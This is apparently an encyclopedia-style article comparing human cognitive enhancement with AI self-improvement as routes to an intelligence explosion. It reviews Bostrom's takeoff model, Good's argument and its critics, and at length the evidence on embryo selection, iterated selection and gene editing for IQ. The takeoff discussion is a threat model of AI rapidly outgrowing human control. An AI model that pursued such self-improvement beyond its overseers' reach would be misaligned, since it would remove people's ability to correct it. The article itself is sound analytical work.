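# Human cognitive enhancement, AI improvement and the speed of AI takeoff

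## Takeoff speed and the two ways of raising intelligence

Human cognitive enhancement is any intervention that raises a person's mental ability, such as a drug, an implant, a genetic change or better schooling. AI improvement raises the ability of machines. Both add to the intelligence available for research, and research leads to better enhancement and better AI, so writers on the future of AI have often discussed the two together. Their main concern is takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond any human. Enhanced people could change when takeoff begins or how long it lasts, or they could arrive too late to affect either.

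Most of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom starts the takeoff when a machine matches a representative adult with the information sources and tools of a developed country. Later the machine matches the combined intellect of humanity, and the takeoff ends when it vastly exceeds it. He fixes both human baselines at their 2014 level, so enhancement cannot postpone a takeoff just by raising the standard machines must meet. He also distinguishes the wait before a takeoff from its duration. Someone can consistently believe that human-level AI is a century away and that superintelligence would follow within a week.

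A slow takeoff, in his classification, lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. A slow takeoff would give governments time to negotiate treaties, train new experts and try one policy after another. A moderate takeoff would leave time to use existing institutions but not to build new ones, and in a fast takeoff the outcome would depend on preparations already in place. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that problems institutions normally work through by long deliberation and slow trial and error would need answers much sooner.

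### Optimization power, recalcitrance and crossover

Bostrom ties the speed of takeoff to two quantities:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists it. Bostrom calls the equation qualitative, and Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, complains that none of its quantities has a unit. The equation is therefore a way to sort arguments, and it gives a date or a duration only with added assumptions.

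The effort comes from the system itself, the project that builds it, and the rest of the world. Crossover is the point after which the system contributes more than the other two combined. Bostrom uses two cases to show why crossover matters. In the simpler one, the system supplies all the effort, puts all its intelligence $I$ into improving itself, and faces a constant recalcitrance $k$. Then $dI/dt = I/k$, so intelligence grows exponentially.

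The other case starts with people supplying a constant effort $c$ while the system's capacity doubles every 18 months. Constant effort can produce steady doubling only if recalcitrance falls in proportion to $1/I$ as the system improves, which gives $dI/dt = cI$. If that pattern continues past crossover, the system adds its own effort to that of the people, and the rate becomes $(c + I)I$. The next doubling then takes 7.5 months instead of 18, capacity has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and the formula gives infinite capacity at 18 months. Bostrom notes that physical limits would intervene first. The rapid growth also depends a good deal on the assumption that improvement keeps getting easier.

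Benthall assumes the opposite, that recalcitrance rises linearly with intelligence, just as the system's own effort does. The rate of improvement then levels off at a constant, so intelligence grows by equal amounts in equal times and there is no explosion. One reason to expect recalcitrance to rise is that researchers find the easy improvements first. Bostrom discusses the exhaustion of easy gains and argues that fast-growing effort could outrun a moderate rise in recalcitrance, so Benthall is wrong to say that he overlooks the possibility. However, Bostrom does not work out a case in which effort and recalcitrance rise together.

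Benthall also argues that it is hard for a system to improve its own ability to predict, which is a large part of intelligence. A system cannot improve on perfectly accurate calculation or run faster than its hardware allows, and it has to get better data from the outside world. These limits are real, but we can infer little about takeoff speed from them unless we know how far below them a human-level system would start.

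There is a separate dispute about how near crossover is. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on Bostrom's book in 2014, set out his argument in ten steps in *Superintelligence 6*. She thought the most controversial step was the assumption that rapid progress before crossover would either be explosive already or bring crossover close. She used Google as an example. If Google makes its search 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its work time, so its next improvements come 1.0005 times as fast. To reach crossover, Google would have to supply most of what its own staff depend on. Grace also looked at renewable energy for evidence that more effort brings faster progress. Public funding jumped around 1980, but several measures of technical progress continued in nearly straight lines. This is one example, which she did not investigate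 further, but it weakens the case for simply assuming that more effort brings faster progress.

### How hard each route is to push

Bostrom finds fairly high recalcitrance in nearly all the human routes. Better nutrition and public health bring steeply diminishing returns, because all but the poorest countries have largely dealt with the worst deficiencies. (A participant in *SRG 4*, an earlier instalment of Grace's reading group, put the average gain from correcting iodine deficiency at 3 or 4 IQ points.) Education probably has diminishing returns too, though many talented people still lack access to it.

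Drugs might improve mental energy, concentration and control over what enters long-term memory. Bostrom thinks progress here could get easier before it gets harder, because pharmacologists have rarely seriously tried to enhance healthy people.

Bostrom thinks the difficulty of genetic enhancement follows a similar U-shape, with larger possible gains. Selective breeding over generations is very hard. Cheap genetic testing makes selection easier, and iterated embryo selection would make it even easier. This method involves several rounds of selection and laboratory breeding of embryo-derived cells before any child is born. Difficulty rises again once the best existing variants are in use. An enhanced child must also grow up before contributing anything, which Bostrom takes as strong evidence against a fast or moderate takeoff by this route.

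Brain implants have very high recalcitrance at first. *SRG 4* lists Bostrom's reasons: surgery is risky, the senses already carry information into the brain well, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks. If engineers solved the problem, recalcitrance might plummet, but most of the resulting intelligence would then be in the computer. Organizations are also hard to improve. People put enormous effort into them, yet humanity's total capacity rises by perhaps a couple of percent a year.

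An AI could be improved through its algorithms, its content or its hardware. The recalcitrance of algorithms, meaning their resistance to improvement, is the hardest to judge. It could be very low if a single missing insight had held everything back, so that discovering it carried a system from below human level to far above it. Content is what a system knows. Bostrom imagines a machine with a ten-year-old's understanding and a computer's reading speed that masters the Library of Congress within weeks. Hardware is the simplest case, because in the short run twice the money buys about twice as many computers, which can run about twice as many copies of the system. Bostrom uses "overhang" for resources of this kind that are already available when human-level software appears.

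Participants in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* doubted the overhangs. One suggested that a machine able to read at great speed would have read most of the internet before reaching human level, and that a project that could gain from more hardware would already have bought it. Language models have since developed much as that objection would suggest, taking in vast amounts of text long before they could do research. Another objection was that the story of the one missing insight fits any technology equally well, including human enhancement. These objections remove some of the sudden gains on Bostrom's list, but they do not affect the slower growth of hardware or the ease of copying a finished program.

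### Good's argument, for machines and for people

The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than Bostrom's equation. The statistician I. J. Good described it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good added that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

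A commenter on *SRG 4* rewrote the passage with "person" in place of "machine". In this version, an ultraintelligent person surpasses everyone else in every intellectual activity. Since improving people is one such activity, that person could produce still better people, and an explosion would follow. The commenter asked whether this argument worked, and someone replied that it did, with the same caveats as the original.

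The logic is the same, but the two versions depend on different facts. In *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of Good's argument, Chalmers (2010) says that one requirement is an "extendible method", a way of making intelligence that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligence. Programs and learning algorithms usually qualify. Ordinary reproduction does not, because people cannot easily improve it to produce more intelligent children, although Chalmers allows that genetic engineering might change this. The human version therefore depends on biologists first turning reproduction, or some treatment of adults, into an extendible method. It also depends on improving people being mainly an intellectual task. Much of that work consists of trials, medical procedures and waiting, which a more intelligent scientist could plan better but would still have to carry out. The machine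 version has a weaker form of the same problem, because AI research needs chips, data and experiments.

Both versions need what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligence. Chalmers considers a case where it fails, in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would never be much more than 20%.

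Specialization is another difficulty for the human version. Another commenter on *SRG 4* imagined a person three standard deviations above the mathematician John von Neumann and pointed out that even this person would lack the time to master every field. A machine could avoid this problem by running copies that each learn a different subject. Chalmers also expects the speed of neurons and the architecture of the brain to limit human enhancement, and suspects that enhanced brains would be "at best a first stage in an intelligence explosion".

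### What enhanced people could do

One role enhanced people could play is in that first stage, as a rival route to superintelligence. *SRG 4* reports Bostrom's view that genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has yet lived. This route raises human intelligence, and AI need not be involved until later, if at all.

Enhanced people could also work on AI. In Bostrom's equation, they would add to the optimization power of the project or of the wider world before crossover, and he expects enhancement to hasten AI for that reason. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025), an essay by someone who works on human intelligence amplification, addresses a concern several people had raised that more very smart people would mean more people building artificial general intelligence whose goals conflict with human ones.

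Enhanced people's judgments about AI risk would affect whether anyone applies the effort at all, which the equation leaves out. Chalmers's argument allows for this, since it holds only "absent defeaters", and his defeaters include disinclination and active prevention as well as disasters. People who understood the dangers better might persuade others to slow down, or might solve the safety problems that made slowing down necessary. On roughly these grounds, a participant in *SRG 4* suggested investigating how efficiently money and research could speed up techniques such as iterated embryo selection, but doubted that it made sense to divert any of the scarce resources then going to AI risk. Another participant replied that smarter people can also come up with more dangerous ideas. The same person could reduce some dangers and add others, so the effect depends on what enhanced people choose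 to work on as well as on how able they are.

### The stages of delay

A laboratory idea takes time to produce any of these effects, and it goes through the same five stages in people and in machines.

| Stage | Enhanced people | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Finding a change that raises ability, such as a drug or a set of genetic variants | Finding a better algorithm, method or chip |
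| Testing | Checking safety and benefit in people, who age at the normal rate | Checking what a finished system can do and whether it is safe to use |
| Production | Making the drug, implant or embryo and carrying out the treatment or pregnancy | Building the hardware and running the computation that creates the model |
| Training | Childhood, schooling and apprenticeship, or retraining for a treated adult | Fitting the model to a particular job, with its tools and background knowledge |
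| Spread | Reaching enough people to affect a field | Running enough copies and bringing them into working practice |

(AI engineers use "training" for the computation that creates a model, which the table counts as production.)

The stages can overlap, so adding up their lengths may overstate the total time. Parents might use an embryo selection method before any long trial had finished, and a company can use a model internally while its testers are still examining it. Some routes also shorten or nearly skip a stage. For example, a drug for working scientists doesn't require waiting for a new generation to grow up.

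Inherited changes are especially hard to test. David Pearce, in his essay on a *biointelligence explosion*, notes that randomised long-term trials of radical genetic enhancement would take decades in a species that lives as long as ours. The need for in vitro fertilization also limits how widely embryo selection can spread. Bostrom stresses that digital minds could pass on skills by copying files to one another, whereas children are born with no memory of what their parents learned.

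### IQ, standard deviation and heritability

Estimates of what enhancement could achieve are usually in IQ points. An IQ test compares a person's score with those of others the same age. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread, at 15 points. On a bell curve, about two thirds of people score within one SD of the average, between 85 and 115. Roughly 2% score above 130, and about one in 740 scores above 145. IQ measures a person's position relative to other people, not an amount of thinking, so someone with an IQ of 150 is not one and a half times as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 100.

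Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a given population, that genetic differences account for. It is not the share of one person's ability that comes from genes, and the average of a highly heritable trait can still change. Average IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, too fast for genetic change to be a plausible explanation. Researchers call this trend the Flynn effect, and it may be ending. *SRG 4* cites an estimate that common genetic variants explain about half the variation in adults' fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Yet the DNA-based predictions it describes, from 2014 or earlier, captured only 1 or 2% of the variation. This gap matters because embryo selection can act only on differences that researchers can predict.

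IQ carries some information about high-level work. *SRG 4* cites research by Robertson and colleagues, who found that even within the top 1% of quantitative ability, test performance predicted differences in later occupational outcomes. This is evidence against a threshold above which extra ability stops mattering. It does not show how much ability affects discovery, which also depends on knowledge, persistence and research taste (skill at choosing which questions and experiments to pursue). Grace's list of open questions in *SRG 4* included how much better a person with an IQ of 150 is at programming or genetics research than a person with an IQ of 120. IQ also does not offer a common scale for people and machines because, as Chalmers observes, abilities that go together in humans need not go together in artificial systems.

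## Embryo selection and genome editing: how large a gain, and when

In vitro fertilization (IVF) usually produces several embryos, and the clinic has to choose which one to transfer first. Embryo selection for intelligence uses a DNA test to make that choice. A laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo, reads the DNA and calculates a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Researchers estimate those effects by comparing the DNA and intelligence test results of up to several hundred thousand people. Because selection chooses among existing embryos without changing their DNA, the gain depends on how much the embryos differ and how well the score predicts those differences.

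### The expected gain

The average gain in IQ points from choosing the top-scoring embryo out of $n$, compared with choosing one at random, is

$$\text{gain} = E_n \times r \times \frac{15}{\sqrt{2}}$$

$E_n$ is how many SDs above the mean the highest of $n$ random draws from a bell curve lies on average. It is 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten. The correlation between the score and IQ is $r$, and $r^2$ is the share of the variance in IQ that the score explains. The last factor adjusts for comparing siblings. About half of a population's genetic variance lies between families and half among siblings in the same family, so the score's SD is smaller among siblings than in the population by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. Dividing 15 points by $\sqrt{2}$ gives 10.6.

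If a score explains 33% of the variance, $r$ is 0.57 and the best of ten embryos gains 1.54 × 0.57 × 10.6, or about 9 points. The independent writer Gwern Branwen gives this as the ceiling in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on the technology of 2016 and 2017. His 33% is an estimate of how much variance common genetic variants would explain if researchers knew the effect of each one.

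Actual scores have been much weaker. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani, Zuk and colleagues used a score that explained 4.3% of the variance in IQ among 919 young Greek men. They paired the men's genomes at random to make 500 imaginary couples and simulated ten embryos for each. The average gain was about 3 points, a little below the 3.4 that the formula gives. With five embryos, a typical yield for an IVF cycle, the gain was about 2.5 points.

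These figures assume that the score predicts IQ as well between siblings as between strangers, which it may not. Parents who carry variants linked to education tend to provide a more educated home, whether or not their child inherits the variants. A score can therefore predict IQ partly because it reflects family circumstances. All of one couple's embryos would grow up in much the same home, so this part of the prediction doesn't help to choose between them.

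In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev bases his upper limit on a large study of siblings, which implies that a score built from common genetic variants could explain at most 14% of the variance in IQ within families. Selecting from ten embryos would then add about 6 points, two thirds of Branwen's figure. Gusev put the variance explained by existing scores at 4.9%, which would add 3.6 points if the scores predicted differences between siblings equally well.

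Newer scores seem to be closer to his ceiling. Their developers report a within-family effect of about 0.36 on test results. Using this for $r$ in the formula gives a gain of 5.9 points from ten embryos. If the developers correct for the unreliability of the tests, the effect rises to between 0.41 and 0.46, and the gain in underlying ability to about 7 points. The correction is reasonable because noise in the tests lowers the measured effect. (Branwen's ceiling of 33% likewise rises to 44% with better tests.) But the results for the newer scores are the developers' own, and independent researchers would need to repeat them.

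The best-known estimate, from Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), is higher, with an average gain of 11.5 points from choosing one embryo in ten. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, gives the assumptions behind their table, which are 10 million simulated couples and an SD of 7.5 points among each couple's embryos. The blogger calls 7.5 conservative because the IQs of real siblings have an SD of 7 to 11 points, but it is conservative only if the score predicts nearly all of those differences. In the formula, $r$ × 10.6 equals 7.5 when a score explains half the variance, whereas the scores of 2014 explained 1 or 2%. Shulman and Bostrom's figure is therefore an estimate of the gain from selection with a far better predictor than anyone has built.

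These estimates differ almost entirely because they use different values of $r$. The table applies the formula to the four levels of accuracy and gives the gains in IQ points.

| Embryos | 4.3% of variance explained | 14% | 33% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 10.0 | 15.3 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 12.9 | 19.8 | 24.3 |

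Returns diminish quickly with more embryos, and going from ten to 1,000 only about doubles the gain. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) cites calculations that a couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to move a trait by one SD. The formula implies roughly the same number for scores a little below Gusev's ceiling.

### From the average gain to one child

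Losses during IVF reduce the gain. The top-scoring embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant, so the parents have to use the next one. Branwen modelled these losses with data from two groups of IVF patients and got average gains of only 0.39 and 0.68 points. If he used the best score available in 2016, a score twice as accurate would raise those gains to about 0.8 and 1.4 points. The usual figures for ten embryos therefore apply to unusually fortunate patients, and couples who produce few healthy embryos would gain very little.

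Individual results also vary widely around the average. Karavani and colleagues considered parents of average IQ who choose from ten embryos using a score that explains 15% of the variance in IQ. Even if the score and the parents' IQs together accounted for everything heritable, which is a generous assumption, the child's expected IQ would be 106, with a 95% range from 88 to 125. About one in four such children would have an IQ below 100.

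Researchers could not follow real embryos into adulthood, so they looked at the height of grown children in 28 large families. Science News' *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work* reported that the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only seven families. In five, that child was shorter than the family average. The height score explained about 24% of the variance in height, several times the share of variance in IQ that the IQ score explained, so using the IQ score to pick the most intelligent sibling would have failed more often.

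Gusev points out that even a 6-point gain is smaller than the average 8-point difference between two tests of the same person a month apart. Parents would struggle to notice the gain in one child, but test noise averages out over thousands of children, so a real 6-point shift would remain in the population's average.

### Commercial tests

*How to Make Superbabies* describes Heliospect as the first company to offer selection specifically for enhancement, with an expected gain of 3 to 7 IQ points. Most of that range comes from differences in the number of embryos. If $r$ is 0.36, the formula gives a similar range for three to twenty embryos, so the claimed gain in predicted IQ is plausible if Heliospect's score is as good as the best that developers have reported.

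Herasight screens embryos for IQ, health risks, height and longevity, according to NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026). *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a blog post comparing the companies, reports Herasight's claim that most customers gain 1 to 4 years of healthy life from its longevity index. The blogger tried the index on a set of twenty embryos and got 1.66 years for the healthiest. Another company, Nucleus, began with an IQ predictor for adults, which Gusev criticised in *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*.

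Professional societies have warned that polygenic embryo screening is not ready for clinical use, and fertility clinics do not offer it as standard care, according to a May 2026 scoping review, *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*. According to a 2026 commentary in Live Science, there is no agreed standard of accuracy, and companies are under little obligation to disclose the studies behind their products. Scores predict best in populations that resemble the people whose DNA was used to build them, as *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* explains, so customers of other ancestries should expect smaller gains.

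Gusev also discusses a stranger problem, found in an analysis of IQ in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. The analysis separated the effects of a child's own variants from effects associated with the parents' variants, and the two had a correlation of −0.59. Variants that seemed to raise IQ in the children who carried them tended to go with lower IQ in the children of parents who carried them. The researchers suspected bias in who had volunteered for the database, but their simulation of a strong bias produced a correlation of only −0.26. Gusev thinks some unidentified confounding is distorting the scores, possibly in ways that would show up in later generations. He doesn't conclude that the same variants really have opposite effects in parents and children.

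Nobody appears to have published a measurement of intelligence in a child born after polygenic selection. The first child born after any polygenic screening, a girl named Aurea, was born in 2020. *Foretelling the Future*, a review from 2025, calls the practice experimental and says most of the evidence comes from models. An article in BioEdge (2025) about criticism from the European Society of Human Genetics says proper studies of embryos would be almost impossible, since researchers might have to wait decades for a predicted disease to appear.

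Selection for cognitive ability could be tested sooner than selection against heart disease, because IQ tests work reasonably well in older children. A trial would still need about 140 selected children and 140 others to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, and nearly 400 in each group for a 3-point difference. Until there are trial results, the evidence for a gain comes from comparisons of naturally conceived siblings. These comparisons are decent evidence for a small gain, because an embryo chosen from a couple's IVF cycle is genetically much like any other sibling.

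### Laboratory-made eggs and iterated selection

An IVF cycle yields a limited number of eggs. In vitro gametogenesis, which means making eggs or sperm from other cells in the laboratory, would remove this limit. Technicians would turn a few skin cells into stem cells, multiply them and then convert them into hundreds of eggs.

One use would be to choose from a larger batch. Selecting the best of 500 embryos would gain 12 points at Gusev's ceiling and 18 or 19 at Branwen's. Branwen expects 1 to 2 SDs (15 to 30 points). The lower figure agrees with the formula, but reaching 2 SDs from 500 embryos would require a score that explains about 87% of the variance in IQ. That is more than most estimates of the total genetic contribution, so his upper figure looks too high for a single round of selection.

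The other use is iterated embryo selection, which the previous section introduced. Carl Shulman described it in its present form in 2009, and he and Bostrom later set it out in four steps:

1. Read the DNA of a batch of embryos and pick those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from the chosen embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm, within six months or less.
3. Combine the new eggs and sperm to make another batch of embryos.
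4. Repeat the cycle until large changes have built up, and only then transfer an embryo to a womb.

Each new generation starts from the average of the embryos chosen in the last one. Eggs and sperm carry a mixture of their parents' chromosomes, so good variants from many donors gradually collect in the same genome. At Gusev's ceiling, choosing one embryo in ten adds 6 points. If every round added that much, five rounds would add about 30 points in two and a half years. With Shulman and Bostrom's 11.5 points a round, they would add nearly 60. Later rounds would add somewhat less as the useful variation ran out. Five generations of ordinary selective breeding in people would take more than a century.

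*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, by tsvibt, includes a variant that doesn't use embryos. Laboratory cells would go through meiosis, the division that produces eggs and sperm, and technicians would select among the products and recombine them directly. He estimates that this could raise a polygenic score by more than 10 SDs for very roughly \$100,000 in a few months. The gain in IQ would be smaller because the score predicts IQ imperfectly. With a score that explains 12% of the variance, about a third of the increase would carry over, giving a gain of more than 3.3 SDs, or 50 IQ points. With Gusev's figure of 4.9%, the same selection would yield about 33 points. Both gains are far above anything ordinary embryo selection could achieve. Weak scores are less of an obstacle here because repeated selection makes up for them.

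Besides costing money, the procedure would produce children much less closely related genetically to the couple who raised them, because the children's genes would come from many donors. Crossing the final embryos with the parents' own cells would restore the relationship but undo much of the gain. Shulman and Bostrom also warn of inbreeding. A project would need to either recruit many donors or use some of its selection to remove harmful recessive variants, which cause disease when a child inherits two copies.

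The whole plan depends on making eggs and sperm that produce healthy people. Besides the DNA sequence, eggs and sperm carry chemical marks on the DNA that help control which genes are active, and the body resets these marks as the cells form. A laboratory must reproduce the resetting, because an embryo with the right genes but the wrong marks may not develop normally. tsvibt considers this the main bottleneck and says biologists do not yet fully understand what the correct marks are or how to produce them in a cell. Iterated selection would have to get the marks right in every round, or at least in the last one.

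Published dates for the first human use of in vitro gametogenesis have so far proved optimistic. When Branwen was writing, most of the successful work was in mice and rats, with some in human cells, and researchers had begun to talk of helping infertile and same-sex couples within 5 or 10 years. Nearly 10 years have now passed. Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly still described the technology as a future priority in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos*. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median date of 2033 for the first live birth from stem-cell-derived eggs or sperm, according to *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum.

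Iterated selection would not follow a first birth straight away, because doctors would probably begin with infertile couples and a single generation, and would want to see healthy children before anyone tried several generations in a dish. Branwen also points out that stem-cell research has no steady cost curve to extrapolate from. Human cloning once seemed close too, but as far as anyone knows it has never happened. 2033 is therefore safer to treat as an early date for iterated selection than as a central estimate. In 2014, Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, and much larger effects if stem-cell-derived eggs and sperm became available.

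### Editing many variants at once

Selection can only choose among variants that the parents or donors already carry, whereas editing could add others. Germline editing alters the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, so the resulting person can pass the change to their children. (Somatic editing alters only the treated person's body, and a later section covers its use in adults.) The usual tool is CRISPR–Cas9, which researchers can direct to a chosen DNA sequence. In 2018, He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose genomes he had edited to try to make them immune to HIV.

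He targeted one gene for one purpose. Intelligence depends on thousands of variants, so raising it would take polygenic editing, which changes many places in the same genome. Visscher and colleagues modelled this for diseases. They took the variants with the largest known effects, assumed that these variants cause the disease, and calculated what would happen if an average genome carried two protective copies of each. In the model, ten edits cut the lifetime risk of type 2 diabetes from 10% to 0.2%, and of coronary artery disease from 6% to 0.1%. The risk of major depression fell much less, from 15% to 9%. Five edits lowered LDL cholesterol by about five SDs.

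Editing would probably change intelligence less. Its effects on cholesterol and triglycerides (another blood fat) are so large because nearly everyone lacks certain powerful protective variants. For other measurements, such as blood pressure, ten edits moved the trait by about one SD. Visscher and colleagues didn't model intelligence, though they think editing might one day change it a great deal. Branwen's *Embryo editing* used 2015 data, in which the strongest variant for fluid intelligence was worth about half an IQ point. Visscher and colleagues put the typical variant's effect on a complex trait below about 1% of an SD, or 0.15 IQ points. An embryo would need at least 100 changes of that size to gain 15 points.

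Nobody can yet make so many precise changes in a human embryo. Engineered forms of CRISPR have made dozens of separate edits in cells. Visscher and colleagues guess that editing tens or hundreds of disease-causing variants could become technically possible around 2055, but consider it highly uncertain whether doing so would then be safe or desirable. Anomaly says only that editing many variants "may be quite a few years away". tsvibt is more optimistic and thinks producing a cell with the desired genome is probably not very hard, at least compared with getting its chemical marks right.

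Even with a perfect editing tool, researchers would need to know which variants to edit. Neighbouring variants are usually inherited together, so a study may link IQ to a variant that has no effect but sits next to one that affects IQ. This hardly matters in embryo selection, because an embryo with the inactive variant will usually have the active one too. But editing only the inactive variant brings no benefit, and the embryo still bears any risk from the edit. For a trait like IQ, if two variants in ten are wrong, about a fifth of the gain is lost. The loss can be much greater for diseases. In the model of coronary artery disease, getting the top two variants wrong shrank the reduction in risk from 32-fold to 9.5-fold.

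Each edit can also damage DNA somewhere else. If the chance of an unwanted change were 1% per edit, an embryo with 100 edits would have a 63% chance of at least one. Many such changes would do no harm, but Visscher and colleagues find that health and fertility fall substantially in their model when off-target effects are both common (a chance of 20% or more) and moderately harmful. Newer techniques make fewer of these errors, and technicians might be able to edit stem cells and discard the damaged ones before making an embryo. But this would again require turning stem cells into healthy eggs, sperm or embryos.

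The intended changes also have side effects. Most variants influence several traits (pleiotropy), and some that protect against one disease raise the risk of another. A variant may also have different effects before birth and in adulthood. Visscher and colleagues say it is very hard to predict how a new combination of variants will affect development in the womb.

Fewer edits might be enough. Treatments for sickle cell disease change fetal haemoglobin by targeting a gene that regulates it, with a much larger effect than that of the common variant at the same place. If a similar target existed for some aspect of intelligence, the 100-edit calculation would no longer apply. But finding one would take far more knowledge of the brain than statistical associations can provide.

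### Law and the new companies

Chinese authorities imprisoned He Jiankui, and many scientists called for a moratorium on reproductive gene editing. British law forbids clinics to implant an edited embryo. In 2015, the US Congress began using annual spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of edited embryos intended for pregnancy. Embryo selection faces fewer barriers. Companies sell it openly in the United States, but Visscher and colleagues note that many jurisdictions allow embryo testing only to prevent serious disease.

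By late 2025, at least two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, had announced plans to develop embryo editing, with the stated aim of preventing inherited disease. Many inherited diseases come from a single faulty gene, so the companies can pursue this aim without solving the problem of making 100 edits to one embryo. Success would still build the safety record and techniques that an enhancement project would need.

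Laws could also diverge between countries. In one international survey, 64% of respondents in India favoured germline editing for intelligence, far more than in any other country surveyed. Visscher and colleagues suggest that if some countries allowed enhancement, others might feel pressure to follow for fear of falling behind. That would shorten the legal part of the delay, but not the biological part.

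### Predictions far beyond the observed range

Estimates of 50 IQ points or more assume that the effects of genetic variants keep adding up in the same way however many of them a person has. Human genetic studies and selection experiments on other species support this assumption, suggesting that most genetic variation is additive, meaning that the effect of each variant depends little on the others. Karavani and colleagues also mention an extraordinarily tall professional basketball player whose polygenic score for height was more than four SDs above average. This is a single case and concerns height rather than intelligence, but the score was consistent with his unusual height even that far above average.

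A simple calculation shows how much room there is for genetic gains. Suppose 10,000 variants have equal effects that add together, and the favourable version of each makes up half the copies in the population. Everyone has two copies of each variant, so the average person has 10,000 favourable copies out of 20,000, with an SD of about 71. A person 7 SDs above average has about 10,500. Each variant in that person's genome would be unremarkable on its own, and an enhancement project could produce such a genome by changing about 500 of the 20,000 copies in an average one. A genome with all 20,000 favourable copies would be 141 SDs above average, which does not correspond to any meaningful level of intelligence. The effects must stop adding together somewhere between these two points, but the calculation does not show where.

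Evidence from existing people does not settle the question either. tsvibt wants to create many people 7 SDs above the mean, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach on a bell curve. Nobody has ever tested such a person. Even 6 SDs is one in a billion, which is too rare to calibrate a score reliably. Favourable variants could also interact harmfully in combinations too rare to appear in any study.

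Evolution gives another reason for caution. If more intelligence had been useful and had few drawbacks, natural selection would probably have produced it already, an argument that tsvibt calls Algernon's law. He replies that some of the old drawbacks no longer matter, such as a brain's need for more energy, now that food is plentiful in many places. That reply is reasonable for energy, but it doesn't cover harm to mental health or to development before birth. Visscher and colleagues find in their model that a large change in a trait can seriously reduce health and fertility if natural selection has been holding that trait near its present average.

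The score would also slowly lose accuracy over several rounds of iterated selection, unless researchers had identified the causal variants. Chromosomes exchange segments in each round, which separates some markers from the causal variants beside them. Schools and homes may change too, and if the same variants matter less in the new environment, the gain shrinks in proportion.

A gain of 2 or 3 SDs for an average embryo would produce people like some who are alive today, and in that range the additive estimate is a reasonable guide. Past 4 or 5 SDs, the estimate is a guess, because nobody has observed such people. Visscher and colleagues mention the option of restricting edits to combinations of protective variants that already occur naturally, which would avoid much of the uncertainty and still allow a substantial change for most embryos.

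Branwen lists two further methods that remain theoretical. The first is to choose among individual sperm, eggs or chromosomes before fertilization, when there is more variation, but technicians cannot read the genome of a sperm or egg without destroying it. The second is to build a complete genome chemically, at a cost he put at around \$1 billion. The table compares all these methods, leaving out the years a child needs to grow up.

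| Method | Likely gain in IQ | Technical status | Estimated first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among 5 to 10 embryos | About 2.5 to 7 points before clinical losses | On sale; no published measurement of a selected child's ability | Already in use; first birth after polygenic screening in 2020 |
| Choosing among about 500 embryos | 12 to 19 points | Needs laboratory-made human eggs | 2033 or later |
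| Choosing sperm, eggs or chromosomes | Perhaps 30 points | No harmless way to read them | No credible date |
| Iterated embryo selection | 30 to 60 points after five rounds, if effects stay additive | Needs reliable laboratory-made eggs and sperm, probably over several generations | Some years after the first birth from such cells |
| Editing 100 or more variants | Up to 15 points per 100 typical variants | Dozens of edits possible in cells; most causal variants unknown | Around 2055 |
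| Building a whole genome | No clear limit in theory | Too expensive and error-prone | Probably decades away |

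## Drugs, implants and other ways to enhance adults

A treatment for adults might help working scientists within months, whereas enhanced children would first have to grow up and train. The shorter wait would be an advantage if takeoff is coming soon, but the methods available today have small effects, and nobody has shown that the more powerful ones would work.

### Stimulants and other drugs

Most of the evidence concerns three stimulants that doctors prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or narcolepsy: methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), amphetamine and modafinil. The first two increase the activity of dopamine and norepinephrine, chemical messengers that affect motivation and attention. Modafinil also affects dopamine, but pharmacologists know less about how it works.

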